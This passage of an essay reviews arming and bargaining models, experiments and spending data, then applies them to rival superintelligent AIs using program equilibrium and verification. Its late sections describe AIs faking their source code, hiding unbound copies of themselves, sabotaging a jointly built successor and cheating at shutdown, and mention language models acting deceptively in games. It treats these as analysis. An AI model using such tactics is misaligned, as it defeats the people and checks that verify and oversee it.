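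Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements try to weaken the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data center could learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and security systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors are near fewer other secrets. It also suggests that AI systems might one day review secret material without passing it on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the particular promise of methods that check compliance while keeping information such as model weights confidential.

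An inspector that could forget what it saw would also make detection safer for the inspected side. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study artificial agents that can commit to forgetting information. Such an agent could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't read. Their main example is a buyer who examines secret information and forgets it if no sale follows. Similarly, an arms inspector could report only whether it had found a violation and delete everything else. But Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have broken into such environments, and a rival that suspected a hidden copy would still have reason to refuse inspection.

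### Seeing what the other side wants

Better knowledge of the stakes can increase arming. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd 2003) models a contest over a prize that is worth the same to both sides but whose value is uncertain. It finds that the sides spend less when only one of them knows the value than when both do or neither does.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 40 or 160, and m is 1. If neither side knows the value, each buys 25 guns. If both know it, each buys 10 for the small prize and 40 for the large one, which is again 25 on average. If only side 1 knows it, side 2 buys 22.5 guns either way, and side 1 buys 7.5 for the small prize and 37.5 for the large one, so each side averages 22.5.

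Side 2 wins 56% of the time in this case, which fits Wärneryd's finding that the uninformed side is more likely to win. But most of its wins come when the prize is small, so it nets less than side 1 on average, 22.5 compared with 32.5. Side 2 would want to learn the prize's value because that would raise its net to 25, even though both sides would then arm more and their combined net would fall from 55 to 50.

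These numbers assume that every gun costs the same. In *Information in Tullock Contests*, Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017) find that when both sides have the same information, improving it can raise or lower their spending, depending on how quickly the cost of extra effort rises.

The evidence on war is more favorable to openness, at least when both sides learn more. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a crisis in which each side decides how long to hold out before backing down, while the risk of a disaster grows. Suppose each side's gain from prevailing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is what a side gets by backing down safely. If neither side knows anything more about its own gain, the crisis ends peacefully 80% of the time. If each learns its own gain exactly, that rises to 87%. This is because a side that finds it has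 little to gain backs down early, and the crisis ends as soon as one side backs down.

However, each side in this model learns about itself, not about its rival. When the sides start out unequal, improving only one side's knowledge can make peace less likely. The model also has no arming or bargaining, so it can't show whether better-informed sides would have bought fewer guns beforehand.

Nearly perfect knowledge may also give a different result from perfect knowledge. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show this with two sides that can attack each other by surprise. Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to each side, a surprise attack leaves the attacker with 90 and the victim with 30, and each side gets 50 if both attack at once. When both sides know all this, peace can last, because attacking a peaceful rival would bring 90 instead of 100.

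Now suppose each side has its own slightly noisy estimate of what peace is worth. Each has to worry that the other's estimate might lead it to attack. By attacking first, a side loses 10 if its rival would have stayed peaceful but gains 20 if its rival was going to attack. Because 20 is more than 10, peace breaks down, however small the noise. More guns don't necessarily help, because they make attacking less rewarding but can also make being attacked worse. So even rivals who can read each other's goals almost perfectly may not get the peace that perfect knowledge would allow.

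### Seeing how the other side will decide

In the standard models, each side already predicts the other's choice correctly, so it learns nothing new from reading its rival's decision procedure, even though this could reveal purchases before a count of the rival's guns would. If side 2 in the opening example read side 1's plan and found the instruction "buy 25 guns", its best reply would still be 25.

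One side can also see exactly how its rival decides whether to arm without seeing the result. In the model with secret arming, the leader knows that the challenger arms 20% of the time, but not whether it has armed this time. To find out, the leader would have to see the random draw or the guns.

Chance may matter as well. Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government and a rebel group that have the same information, but chance may change the rebels' strength after the government proposes a division. If the two start out equal and war would destroy 40% of the resources, no division is safe once a swing in either direction could give the stronger side more than an 83% chance of winning. Reading a rival's procedure would show how the rival would respond to such a swing, but wouldn't prevent one.

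A visible procedure can even hurt its owner if it reveals the lowest offer the owner would accept, because the rival can then offer exactly that. The unarmed challenger gets 25 on average when the leader can't tell that it is unarmed, and 20 when the leader can. A side that expected its rival to read everything would therefore have a reason to arm first, to raise the lowest offer it would accept. Rivals who plan to merge on terms based on relative power would face the same incentive.

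Reading each other's procedures could reduce arming if one side's choice depended on what it read. For instance, a side could promise to stay unarmed only if the other side's code contained the same promise. This requires the sides to be able to commit to their promises as well as see each other's code.

| What becomes visible | Risk of war | Arming |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, after a side has built them | Falls, and disappears if detection is good enough | Can rise, because a side gets better terms by showing its guns |
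| A build-up, in time to stop it | Falls, and disappears if detection is good enough | Sharp shifts stop if detection is good enough, but small steps continue; weaker detection can increase arming |
| Guns together with other military secrets | Can rise, because inspections make an attack more attractive | Continues if the risk leads a side to refuse inspections |
| The value of the prize, or a side's own stakes | Falls when both of two equal sides learn their own stakes, but can rise when only one of two unequal sides does | Can rise when an uninformed side catches up with an informed one |
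| The decision procedure, without any commitment | Little change if the rival could already predict the choice | Little change, or a rise if a side arms to improve the lowest offer it would accept |

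## Checking the models against experiments and spending data

Experimenters can test several of the models' predictions: how much equal rivals arm, whether they arm more when the contest is more decisive or war is less destructive, whether a poorer side puts a larger fraction of its resources into arms, and whether expecting a settlement reduces arming.

### Contests over a fixed prize

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, ran three versions of a fixed-prize contest with 104 students at an American university. In the simplest version, 32 students played 30 rounds against randomly chosen opponents for a prize of 60 points, worth $2, with m = 1. The model predicts that each player will spend 15 points. Players spent an average of 29.3, which left each pair with an average of 1.4 of the 60 points instead of the predicted 30.

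According to Kimbrough and Sheremeta, people in such experiments typically spend 50% to 200% more than the model predicts, and practice reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it. In their own experiment, about 70% of the students showed no clear trend over the 30 rounds, and among the rest, more raised their spending than lowered it.

The students spent more than was sensible, even against aggressive opponents. Against an opponent who spends 29.3 points, the best reply is to spend about 12.6, which wins 30% of the time and nets 5.4 points on average. Matching the opponent's spending nets 0.7. The difference is worth only about 16 cents, and the experimenters paid for just five of the 30 rounds, so the students had little reason to work this out.

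People may overspend because they enjoy winning. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite experiments in which subjects spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Abbink's survey, *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, mentions spite as another explanation. People may also misjudge their chances of winning.

Simple mistakes could also account for much of the excess. Someone who picked a number between 0 and 60 at random would average 30, almost exactly what the students spent. When the right amount is 15, there is more room to err upwards than downwards, and when the prize is worthless, every error is upwards. But people don't choose blindly, as Abbink reports that spending changes broadly as the model predicts when experimenters vary m.

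### Contests over what both sides produce

People don't over-arm in every kind of experiment. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the guns-versus-butter model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. Pairs of players divided their total output according to the ratio form, rather than by a winner-take-all lottery. The 12 treatments differed in decisiveness (m was 1 or 4), in how unequal the players' resources were, and in whether players kept the same partner.

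According to Abbink's survey, players spent somewhat less on fighting than the model predicts, but they came much closer to its prediction than to the cooperative outcome, in which they would have spent almost nothing. They spent more when m was 4. The paradox of power generally appeared where the model predicts it and not elsewhere.

The main exception was that poor players generally held something back when they should have put everything into fighting. In the basic model with m = 4, a side should commit everything to fighting if it has less than two thirds of its rival's resources. Abbink points out that any mistake by such a player can only reduce spending. Mistakes may also tend to reduce spending by other players, because with m = 4 even equal sides should spend 80% of their resources on guns, which leaves more room for errors below the prediction than above it. Mistakes may therefore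 partly explain why people over-arm in one kind of experiment and under-arm in the other. The lack of an outright winner may also have made fighting less tempting.

Some of the restraint was probably deliberate. Durham and colleagues found that players strayed further from the model's prediction, toward cooperation, when they kept the same partner. They also strayed further in the sixteenth round than overall, which suggests they were learning to cooperate. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014) also found that repeated play reduced arming considerably, often after a lot of early conflict.

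The model predicts behavior best when one side can see what the other has done. Abbink describes an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which a defender first chose how much to spend on fortifications, and an attacker saw this and chose how much to spend on attacking. Attackers made the best possible choice 86% of the time, and defenders, who had to anticipate the attacker's response, did so 65% of the time. More than half of the outcomes matched the prediction exactly, rising to over two thirds in the final rounds, and players did not systematically overspend.

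Results vary much more when the rules are looser. Powell and Wilson let groups of six people arm, defend themselves and attack one another at any moment. Some groups lost 86% of what they could have earned, while others lost 29%. In a later version, players could talk and form alliances, but alliances made no significant difference to the losses. With so few groups and such varied results, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

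Duffy and Kim tested how a government affects the choice between producing and preying. In groups of ten, each player chose to produce goods or to prey on the producers. In some groups, an additional player acted as a government that decided how much every producer had to spend on defence, and earned more when the group produced more. The model predicts that such a government will choose just enough defence to deter all predators. Groups with a government approached the outcome the model predicted for them faster than groups without one. In one group without a government, producers spent so little on defence that at times everyone became a predator. The experiment had only three groups of each kind.

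### Choosing between an armed peace and war

These experiments go straight from arming to a division or a fight. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) instead let people choose between settling and fighting, to test the prediction that rivals who can eliminate each other will fight more when the future matters more.

In each game, two of the 72 students competed for 100 points per round, and each paid 30 for arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize evenly and paid for arms again in every later round. If either chose to fight, the war destroyed 30 points in the first round, and a random draw picked a winner, who received the full 100 in every later round without paying for arms. The loser got nothing more. The students knew how likely the game was to continue after each round.

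| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The change from the first row to the second strongly supports the prediction. Students fought more when the future was longer, because fighting ended the spending on arms. They were less sensitive to the size of the gain. They chose to fight about equally often in the second and third rows, although fighting earned 15 points more than settling in the second and 75 more in the third. The last column also shows that peace is fragile when either side can end it. With only one round to play, 73% of choices were for settlement, but only about half of the pairs settled.

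This experiment can't show whether a settlement reduces arming, since the arms were fixed. In an appendix, McBride and Skaperdas let both sides choose their guns and have one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They find that each side chooses exactly as many guns before a settlement as before a war. The side receiving the offer uses its guns to raise the minimum it will accept, and the side making the offer uses its guns to lower that minimum.

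Smith, Houser and colleagues add the missing step in *The Costs of Conflict*. Their subjects played a repeated game in which they first chose how much to spend on arms and then whether to split a resource or fight over it. In some treatments, a war destroyed the same amount regardless of how heavily the two sides had armed, while in others it destroyed more when they had more arms.

A numerical example shows why this should matter. Suppose two sides contest 100 in each of five rounds, and whatever a war destroys is lost in every round. If war always destroys 30%, two sides with 10 guns each will settle, because peace is worth 200 to each of them and war only 165. With 25 guns each, they will fight, because peace is worth only 125 and war is worth 150. But if war destroys 1% for every gun on either side, they will settle in both cases. More guns still reduce the value of peace, but they reduce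 the value of war by at least as much.

Smith and colleagues found that people cooperated nearly a third more often when destruction depended on arms. People also armed more and cooperated more when arms were cheaper. The researchers attribute this to the greater damage that well-armed rivals would do in a war, although cheaper arms also make an armed peace less expensive. Lacomba and colleagues found that people cooperated more when the loser of a conflict could destroy the goods before the winner took them.

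These results support the models' account of when armed rivals settle. They are weaker evidence about how many guns rivals buy beforehand, because a treatment can make peace more common without reducing spending on arms. In an arms-race experiment by Abbink (2019), players could build up weapons over several rounds, and the player with more weapons could pay to attack the other and almost wipe out its future earnings. Trade between the players made an attack less likely, but not necessarily a costly arms race. This fits the earlier two-period example, in which trade prevented a war but left both sides with as many guns.

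Openness may not always help. In the same experiment, deterrence was stronger when players couldn't see each other's weapons, perhaps because neither could be sure of having more.

In Abbink, Dong and Huang's (2022) experiment, one side knew that its rival would soon grow stronger and could accept the rival's offer or fight at once. Participants started fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself, as Fearon's account implies. Communication and repeated play also made wars less frequent.

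### Offers made before anyone arms

In the other two versions of Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment, one player could offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest. In one version the offer was binding, so the player who made it got the whole prize if the other accepted. In the other version, the player who accepted the money could still compete.

In theory, a binding offer of 15 should be enough to prevent the contest, because that is what the other player could expect to earn by competing. A non-binding offer should not prevent it, because the other player will always take the offer and still compete.

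| | No offers | Non-binding offers | Binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests avoided, predicted | – | 0% | 100% |
| Contests avoided, observed | – | 14% | 68% |
| Average spending by each player who competed | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| Joint earnings, predicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Joint earnings, observed | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

Binding offers helped the most, as predicted, but people rejected almost a third of them. The average rejected offer was 23.3, but people who rejected an offer and competed netted about 3.5. They may have wanted the chance to win, or thought it unfair that a player chosen at random should get most of the prize. People accepted only 17% of offers below 20, 69% of offers between 20 and 40, and every offer above 40. Proposers seem to have expected this, since their average offer was 26.2.

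Non-binding offers worked better than the theory predicts. Players made one 68.5% of the time, and some recipients kept their side of the bargain when they could have taken the money and competed anyway. Only 39% of the gain came from avoided contests, and the rest came from lower spending in the contests that still took place. Offers may have signaled goodwill, since players who made larger offers later spent less.

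The players bargained before spending anything, so a binding offer worked like an arms contract rather than an armed settlement. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their results might change if players armed first, as we would expect from the models of armed settlement.

### Which results might hold for other kinds of agents

The subjects in these experiments were people, typically students playing for small sums. Agents with different motives or better reasoning might behave differently.

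The excess spending is the result least likely to carry over to superintelligent rivals. Agents that cared only about their own winnings and calculated correctly would each spend 15 on the prize of 60, not 29.3, though that 15 would still be lost to arming.

Better calculation would also remove some of the restraint. Purely self-interested agents wouldn't honour a non-binding payment, so they would fight the 14% of contests that people avoided this way. They might also lack the goodwill that made people spend less after an offer. But they would accept every adequate binding offer, so they would avoid all of those contests rather than two thirds of them.

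McBride and Skaperdas found some direct evidence that understanding brings people closer to the model. After the games, they asked the students whether a higher chance of another round had made them more likely to fight, and why. Of the 52 who said it had and gave a reason, 67% had fought more often at both of the higher chances than when there was only one round, compared with 20% of the other 20 students. The students answered after they had played, so some may have worked out the reason later. But the result suggests that clear thinking needn't lead to peace, since in this game it made people more likely to fight when they expected more rounds.

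People may not be the only agents that would reject low offers. Rejecting an offer left people worse off, but the prospect of rejection probably helped raise the average offer to 26.2, above the predicted 15. A purely self-interested agent that could visibly commit to refusing anything below 30 would also have reason to do so, in order to get better offers. If its rival had already committed to offering no more than 20, the two would end up in a contest that both wanted to avoid.

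The responses to decisiveness and to unequal resources seem the most likely to carry over to superintelligent rivals. In the model, they follow from what a side gains and gives up with each extra gun, not from enjoyment of victory or a sense of fairness. People matched these predictions reasonably well despite their mistakes, and agents that made fewer mistakes should match them more closely, provided their contest resembled the model's.

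### What arming costs outside the laboratory

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world spent more than $2 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, or about 2.3% of world output. Skaperdas and Vaidya, who cite this estimate, note that few countries spend less than 1% of their output, while Saudi Arabia spends around 7%. McBride and Skaperdas give an average of about 2.5% for 2007 and say that completely disarmed states are hard to find, apart from tiny ones such as Andorra and San Marino. Most countries are at peace with their neighbours most of the time, so this pattern looks like armed peace.

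Not all of this spending is an arming loss. Armed forces also rescue people after disasters and protect shipping from pirates, and some military spending pays for fighting wars, not for bargaining under the threat of one. Military research has civilian benefits too. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention its role in the origins of the internet and computers, but ask why a government that wanted such benefits wouldn't fund civilian research directly.

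According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, official figures leave out some spending on intelligence, long-term care for veterans, and nominally civilian research that is really military. The figures also exclude the economic cost of raising the money. One American estimate is that raising an extra dollar through income tax costs the economy about 20 cents on top of the dollar itself. If that held everywhere, military spending of 2.3% of output would cost nearly another 0.5% of output.

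Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict far exceed the deadweight losses economists usually study, which arise when taxes or tariffs discourage worthwhile work or trade. They cite estimates of these losses of 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for taxation and 0.01% to 0.2% for trade restrictions. World military spending is more than ten times the highest trade estimate but slightly below the highest tax estimate. The comparison is also uneven, because the tax estimates exclude the revenue, which the government can still spend on something useful, while the military figure includes every dollar spent.

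Their argument is stronger when they include the damage from wars and other violence. They cite an estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States alone $4–6 trillion, which they convert to 1.25–2% of GDP a year. Another study finds that countries with civil wars lose about 20% of GDP over the ten years after the fighting starts, compared with similar countries at peace. A third estimates the average cost of conflict across a large sample of countries at 8% of consumption, and at around half in many poor ones. These figures are good evidence that conflict is expensive, but much of the cost is damage from fighting rather than a loss from arming.

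The spending figure of 2.3% seems far too low to fit the models, since equal rivals in the basic guns-versus-butter model spend half of their resources on guns. If the rivals split the surplus from peace and m is 1, they would spend as little as 2.3% only if war would destroy about 98% of their butter. That much destruction may be plausible for a nuclear war, but not for most rivalries.

The fixed-prize model fits the figure more easily. Two countries of equal size would each spend 2.3% of their output if they divided a yearly prize worth about 9% of one country's output in proportion to their chances of winning. A prize of that size could be realistic for rivals who dispute some territory or influence but not everything they produce. Repeated dealings, norms and an advantage for the defender could also keep spending low. Nobody knows how much is in dispute or how decisive a war would be,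 so we can't tell from a single spending total which explanation is right.

Changes in the prize's value provide a better test. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Dube and Vargas's study of Colombia, where oil prices rose 137% between 1998 and 2005. In the average oil-producing municipality, the rise increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14%. This supports the prediction that people put more into a conflict when the prize is worth more. But the study measured attacks rather than arming, and it can't show how much of the extra effort the two sides would still have made if they had expected to settle.

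## Testing whether a binding agreement removes the arming

In the laboratory, binding offers prevented about two thirds of contests. These offers worked like arms contracts, which human states have no court to enforce, but software agents that can read each other's code might not need a court.

### What an early contract would be worth

In the earlier example, each side has resources of 100 and war would destroy half the butter. Rivals who arm and then split the surplus build 33 guns each and end with 67 units of butter each. If neither side arms, they have 200 units of butter between them, so both gain from any division that gives each side more than a third of the total. An even split gives each side 100.

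If these talks fail, both sides will arm and then settle, so the disagreement point is the armed settlement, which gives each side 67, rather than war. The terms of an agreement still depend on the guns each side would have built without it, even though those guns are never built.

The forecast matters more when the sides differ. In the earlier example with productivities of 4 and 1, the less productive side took 167 of the 250 units of butter. Without guns, the two sides would make 500 units. If they started from the forecast of 83 and 167 and split the other 250 equally, they would get 208 and 292. The less productive side would get the larger share because of the guns it would have built without an agreement.

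A strong side therefore has less reason to reject an arms contract than to reject a norm against threats, because the contract removes the need to build guns and the settlement still fully reflects each side's strength.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two players can make such a deal if each hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other's program. The paper's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched ends up worse off than under mutual cooperation. Neither player can therefore gain by submitting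 a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

An arms version could be "hold no guns and accept half the butter if your program does the same; otherwise build 33 guns". The table compares it with two simpler programs. If the programs don't match, the two sides split the surplus as before.

| One side's program | Its butter if the rival's program is conditional | If the rival always builds 33 guns | If the rival never arms |
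|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 100 | 67 | 125 |
| Always builds 33 guns | 67 | 67 | 125 |
| Never arms | 42 | 42 | 100 |

The conditional program does at least as well as the other two, whatever the rival submits. A more sophisticated program wouldn't do better either. The best reply to 33 guns is 33 guns, so a side whose program doesn't match its rival's can't get more than 67.

An unconditional promise to stay unarmed is the worst choice in the table, because the rival then has no reason to make the same promise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise by only one player never leads both to cooperate.

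However, reading code doesn't guarantee disarmament. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, an equilibrium in fixed actions remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores the other's code. Two programs that always build 33 guns are therefore also in equilibrium. Either side could switch to the conditional program without losing anything, but it would gain only if the other switched too.

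Conditional programs can also support very unequal divisions. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that their independent choices could produce, as long as each gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the example, a program could respond to a mismatch by putting all 100 of its side's resources into guns. The rival's best reply would be about 15 guns, leaving it with 27 units of butter. The punishing side would get 58, less than the 67 it could get by arming normally, so it would carry out this threat only if its program were binding.

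Binding programs make disarmament possible, but they also give the sides more to disagree about. Each side's share of the 200 has to be between 67 and 133 with the ordinary forecast, while any share between 27 and 173 can be an equilibrium with the harsher threat.

### Promises about promises

Conditional promises can be circular. If each side promises to match the other's guns, zero each satisfies both promises, but so does 50 each. If each promises to build one more gun than the other, no numbers satisfy both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's. The paper avoids the problem by making each promise depend on the other side's promise, not on the resulting action. A side can promise to disarm if its rival has signed a certain text, but it can't make that promise depend on whether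 the rival actually disarms.

They prove that any two-player game has a set of such commitments that can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its threat-point payoff. A player can always decline to commit, and the other side's commitment then can't depend on what that player privately decides to do.

Their theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because it lets players coordinate their chance moves, which matters when a prize can't be divided. Suppose two players each choose whether to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Players who randomize separately can average at most 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. Tossing a shared coin to decide who gives way would give them an average of 5 each. They can do this without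 a trusted person to toss the coin. Each secretly writes down 1 or 2, and a contract says that one player gives way if the numbers match and the other if they don't. If either player picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

The loser of such a lottery has to be unable to fight afterwards. If a side that would win a war 90% of the time agrees to a lottery at those odds, but attacks whenever it loses the lottery, it will get the prize 99% of the time. An arms contract has the same weakness. Two unarmed sides with 200 units of butter to share are as tempted to buy the first gun as they were at the start, so the promise not to arm must hold at least until they have divided the butter.

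A merger would deal with this because no separate side would remain to break the promise. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that two AIs could merge either by verifiably adopting the same compromise goals or by jointly building a successor. Humans can't do either, so if AIs can, the human record of armed peace may tell us little about them.

### Programs that don't have to be copies

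Tennenholtz's program works only if both sides submit exactly the same text. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026, AXRP podcast, episode 49) that an extra space in one program would make both defect. Writing "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" in one program and "if the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" in the other would have the same effect. Rivals who could talk beforehand might agree on a text, but programs written separately would almost never match.

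One alternative is for a program to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can find such a proof. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem says that a statement with this property is provable. FairBot defects against a program that defects, because there is no proof of cooperation to find. Researchers have written an automated system that takes pairs of programs and produces these cooperation proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

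Another alternative is for a side's program to simulate the rival's program. It could hold no guns 5% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise copy what the simulated rival does. If both sides do this, each simulation contains another, but the chain stops after an average of 20 steps, and every program in it holds no guns. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider such programs relatively robust because they respond the same way to rival programs that behave the same, even if the rivals' code differs.

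*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which Kovarik and colleagues find that simulation can help when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

Practical attempts have had mixed results. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, programs could read each other's code, but analyzing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models in such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* describes the models' behavior as sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

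These results are better evidence about the entrants than about superintelligences. Still, the tournament winner that Oesterheld remembers looked like a program that deserves cooperation, as an arming rival would want to.

### Counting an arms race without paying for it

In the LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, cousin_it (2017) argues that an AI has the same problem when it cooperates with another AI as when it builds its own successor. In both cases, it has to be sure that an agent it can't fully understand will serve its goals. In the comments, readers debate whether a friendly AI and one whose only goal is to make paperclips would arm before they reached an agreement.

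One commenter suggests that if war would destroy an amount X, it would be better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. Another replies that this gives the paperclip AI a reason to make itself harder to defeat. It would invest in defenses or weapons, starting an arms race that lasted until negotiation became more profitable. The reply to this objection is that the paperclip AI "doesn't need to invest anything", because the bargain would already account for the predicted losses from an arms race or a war.

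The objection describes the armed settlement from the earlier models, while the answer describes an arms contract. They differ on when the two sides can first make a binding agreement. If they can make one before buying guns, the answer is right, and each side in the example gets 100 instead of 67. If they can't, the paperclip AI has as much reason to arm as a side in any other model of arming before bargaining. The objector seems to see this, and asks whether the AIs would meet before the arms race could start.

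The example given in support of the answer is poor evidence that the ability to arm would affect the merger's terms without anyone having to arm. In it, the paperclip AI has a button that can destroy half of what the other AI values, so the merged AI gives more weight to paperclips. But the button already exists, so someone has already used resources to build it. To support the claim, the paperclip AI would have to get the same terms for a button it could build but hadn't.

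The answer also relies on a strong definition of rationality. Two AIs would merge at once "as long as both use correct decision theory", and an agent that failed to achieve a mutual interest wouldn't count as rational. This makes the conclusion true by definition but doesn't show that real superintelligences would meet the definition. The discussion later includes a concession that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that almost nothing is known about it.

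Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) are more cautious in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, arguing that AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at least as good as a human's, might engage in conflict that is costly by the AGIs' own standards. They call a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that everyone involved would prefer. By that definition, a peaceful armed settlement is a costly conflict too, because both sides would prefer the same division without the guns.

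They also argue that a conflict that looks costly to humans might not be costly to the AGIs. For instance, an agent that valued its rival's losses for their own sake might gain nothing from a contract that saved both of them resources. That goal seems unusual, though, since an AI that valued only paperclips would not care about a thumbtack-making rival's losses for their own sake.

### Advantages that vanish when shown

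An arms contract based on a forecast requires an accurate forecast. Suppose side 1 has a secret weapon design that would give it 110 units of butter in an armed settlement and leave side 2 with 40. Side 1 will refuse an even split of the 200 units. It can't simply show side 2 the design, because side 2 could then prepare a defense and the forecast would go back to 67 each.

A commenter in the cousin_it discussion proposes that side 2 first bind itself to give side 1 a bigger share if the design turns out to be real. If they split the 50 units that the contract saves, side 1 gets 135 and side 2 gets 65. Both do better than with guns, and side 2 gives up nothing extra if side 1 was bluffing. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) develop the general idea in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. They model agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side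 has committed to use it acceptably, and prove that this is enough for efficient agreements under certain conditions.

Other commenters doubt that the conditions would hold:

- Side 1 gives something away just by saying that it has an advantage, since side 2 may start looking for it.
- The advantage might be a way to cheat on commitments, in which case side 1 would have to disclose the flaw in the very method that protects it.
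- Side 2 may have to open its own code to prove that it is bound, and so reveal its own secrets.

One commenter concludes from the last problem that the sides would need a neutral arbiter with control over all their resources before they could start bargaining, which would practically be the merger they were trying to negotiate. An inspector that could forget what it had seen, like Schlegel and Sun's agents, might serve the same purpose with much less power.

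The sides could also learn their strength by testing it. One proposal in the discussion is to fight a simulated war, or a real one in 1% of the universe, and treat the result as binding. This would waste much less than a full war, but a side could bluff by putting its best weapons into the test, or hold back a weapon that worked only once. Another commenter suspects that a lack of information serious enough to cause a war might also stop the sides from agreeing on how to exchange information.

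### How good verification has to be

The simplest objection in the discussion is that any source code can be faked, and that more advanced agents would be better at faking it. But the sides don't need perfect proof that the code is genuine, which may well be impossible. In the example, signing gives each side 100 if the other is honest. If being deceived meant losing everything, a side that cared only about its average result would still rather sign than arm as long as the chance of deception was below one third.

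The contract also has to discourage cheating. A side that secretly bought a few guns against an unarmed rival would be sure to win a war, so splitting the surplus would give it 150. If a side caught in time gets only the 67 that an armed settlement gives, cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of being caught is above 60%. If a cheater could take all 200, that chance would have to be above 75%.

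These thresholds depend on how much arming the contract would save, so rivals can tolerate worse verification when they would otherwise arm more heavily. If war would destroy 90% of the butter, for example, each side would keep 91 units even in an armed settlement, so it would sign only if the chance of losing everything to deception was below 9%.

The sides might also arrange the deal so that they need less proof. One commenter imagines the rivals agreeing on the design of a joint AI, building it at a site both monitor, moving their resources to it gradually, and then shutting themselves down. Another points out that either side could cheat at shutdown. Gradual transfer should reduce that risk. If each side hands over 5 of its 100 units at a time, a side that stops partway is never more than about 5 units ahead, and by the end it has almost nothing left to fight with.

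A binding contract protects only against cheating with resources that the other side knows about. Software can copy itself, so an AI could sign the contract and leave an unbound copy with an unlisted factory. Reading the signer's code would reveal nothing wrong, because the signer might sincerely intend to keep its promise or have deleted its memory of the copy. Both sides would need to know where all the significant computers and factories were, as well as what the signing program would do.

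### Successors that neither side can check

A joint successor may also be hard to verify. Reading an AI's parameters doesn't necessarily show how it will behave, and one side might sabotage the successor's training in a way the other couldn't detect. cousin_it adds that an agent that insists on fully proving its successor safe can approve only successors weaker than itself, so each successor in a chain would be weaker than the last.

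The rivals would have some advantages over human inspectors, because they could train the successor together, examine it in a sealed test environment, and hold it in joint custody. A strong enough successor might behave well in every test and still serve only one rival, but they would have to weigh that risk against the cost of arming.

An arms contract requires less of the successor than a merger does. To keep both sides at zero guns, it only has to recognize weapons and stop anyone from making them. It doesn't have to be cleverer than its makers at anything else, or understand what either of them ultimately wants. If rivals could build a successor they both trusted to do this, they could avoid most of the loss from arming before working out how to combine their goals. But deciding what counts as a weapon could be hard, since a superintelligence might use ordinary factories or software for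 military purposes.

### Incompatible promises

Even if both sides can bind themselves, they may bind themselves to different divisions. In the example, each side's share can be anything from 67 to 133. Neither wants to be seen to accept 67, so both have a reason to commit to demanding more.

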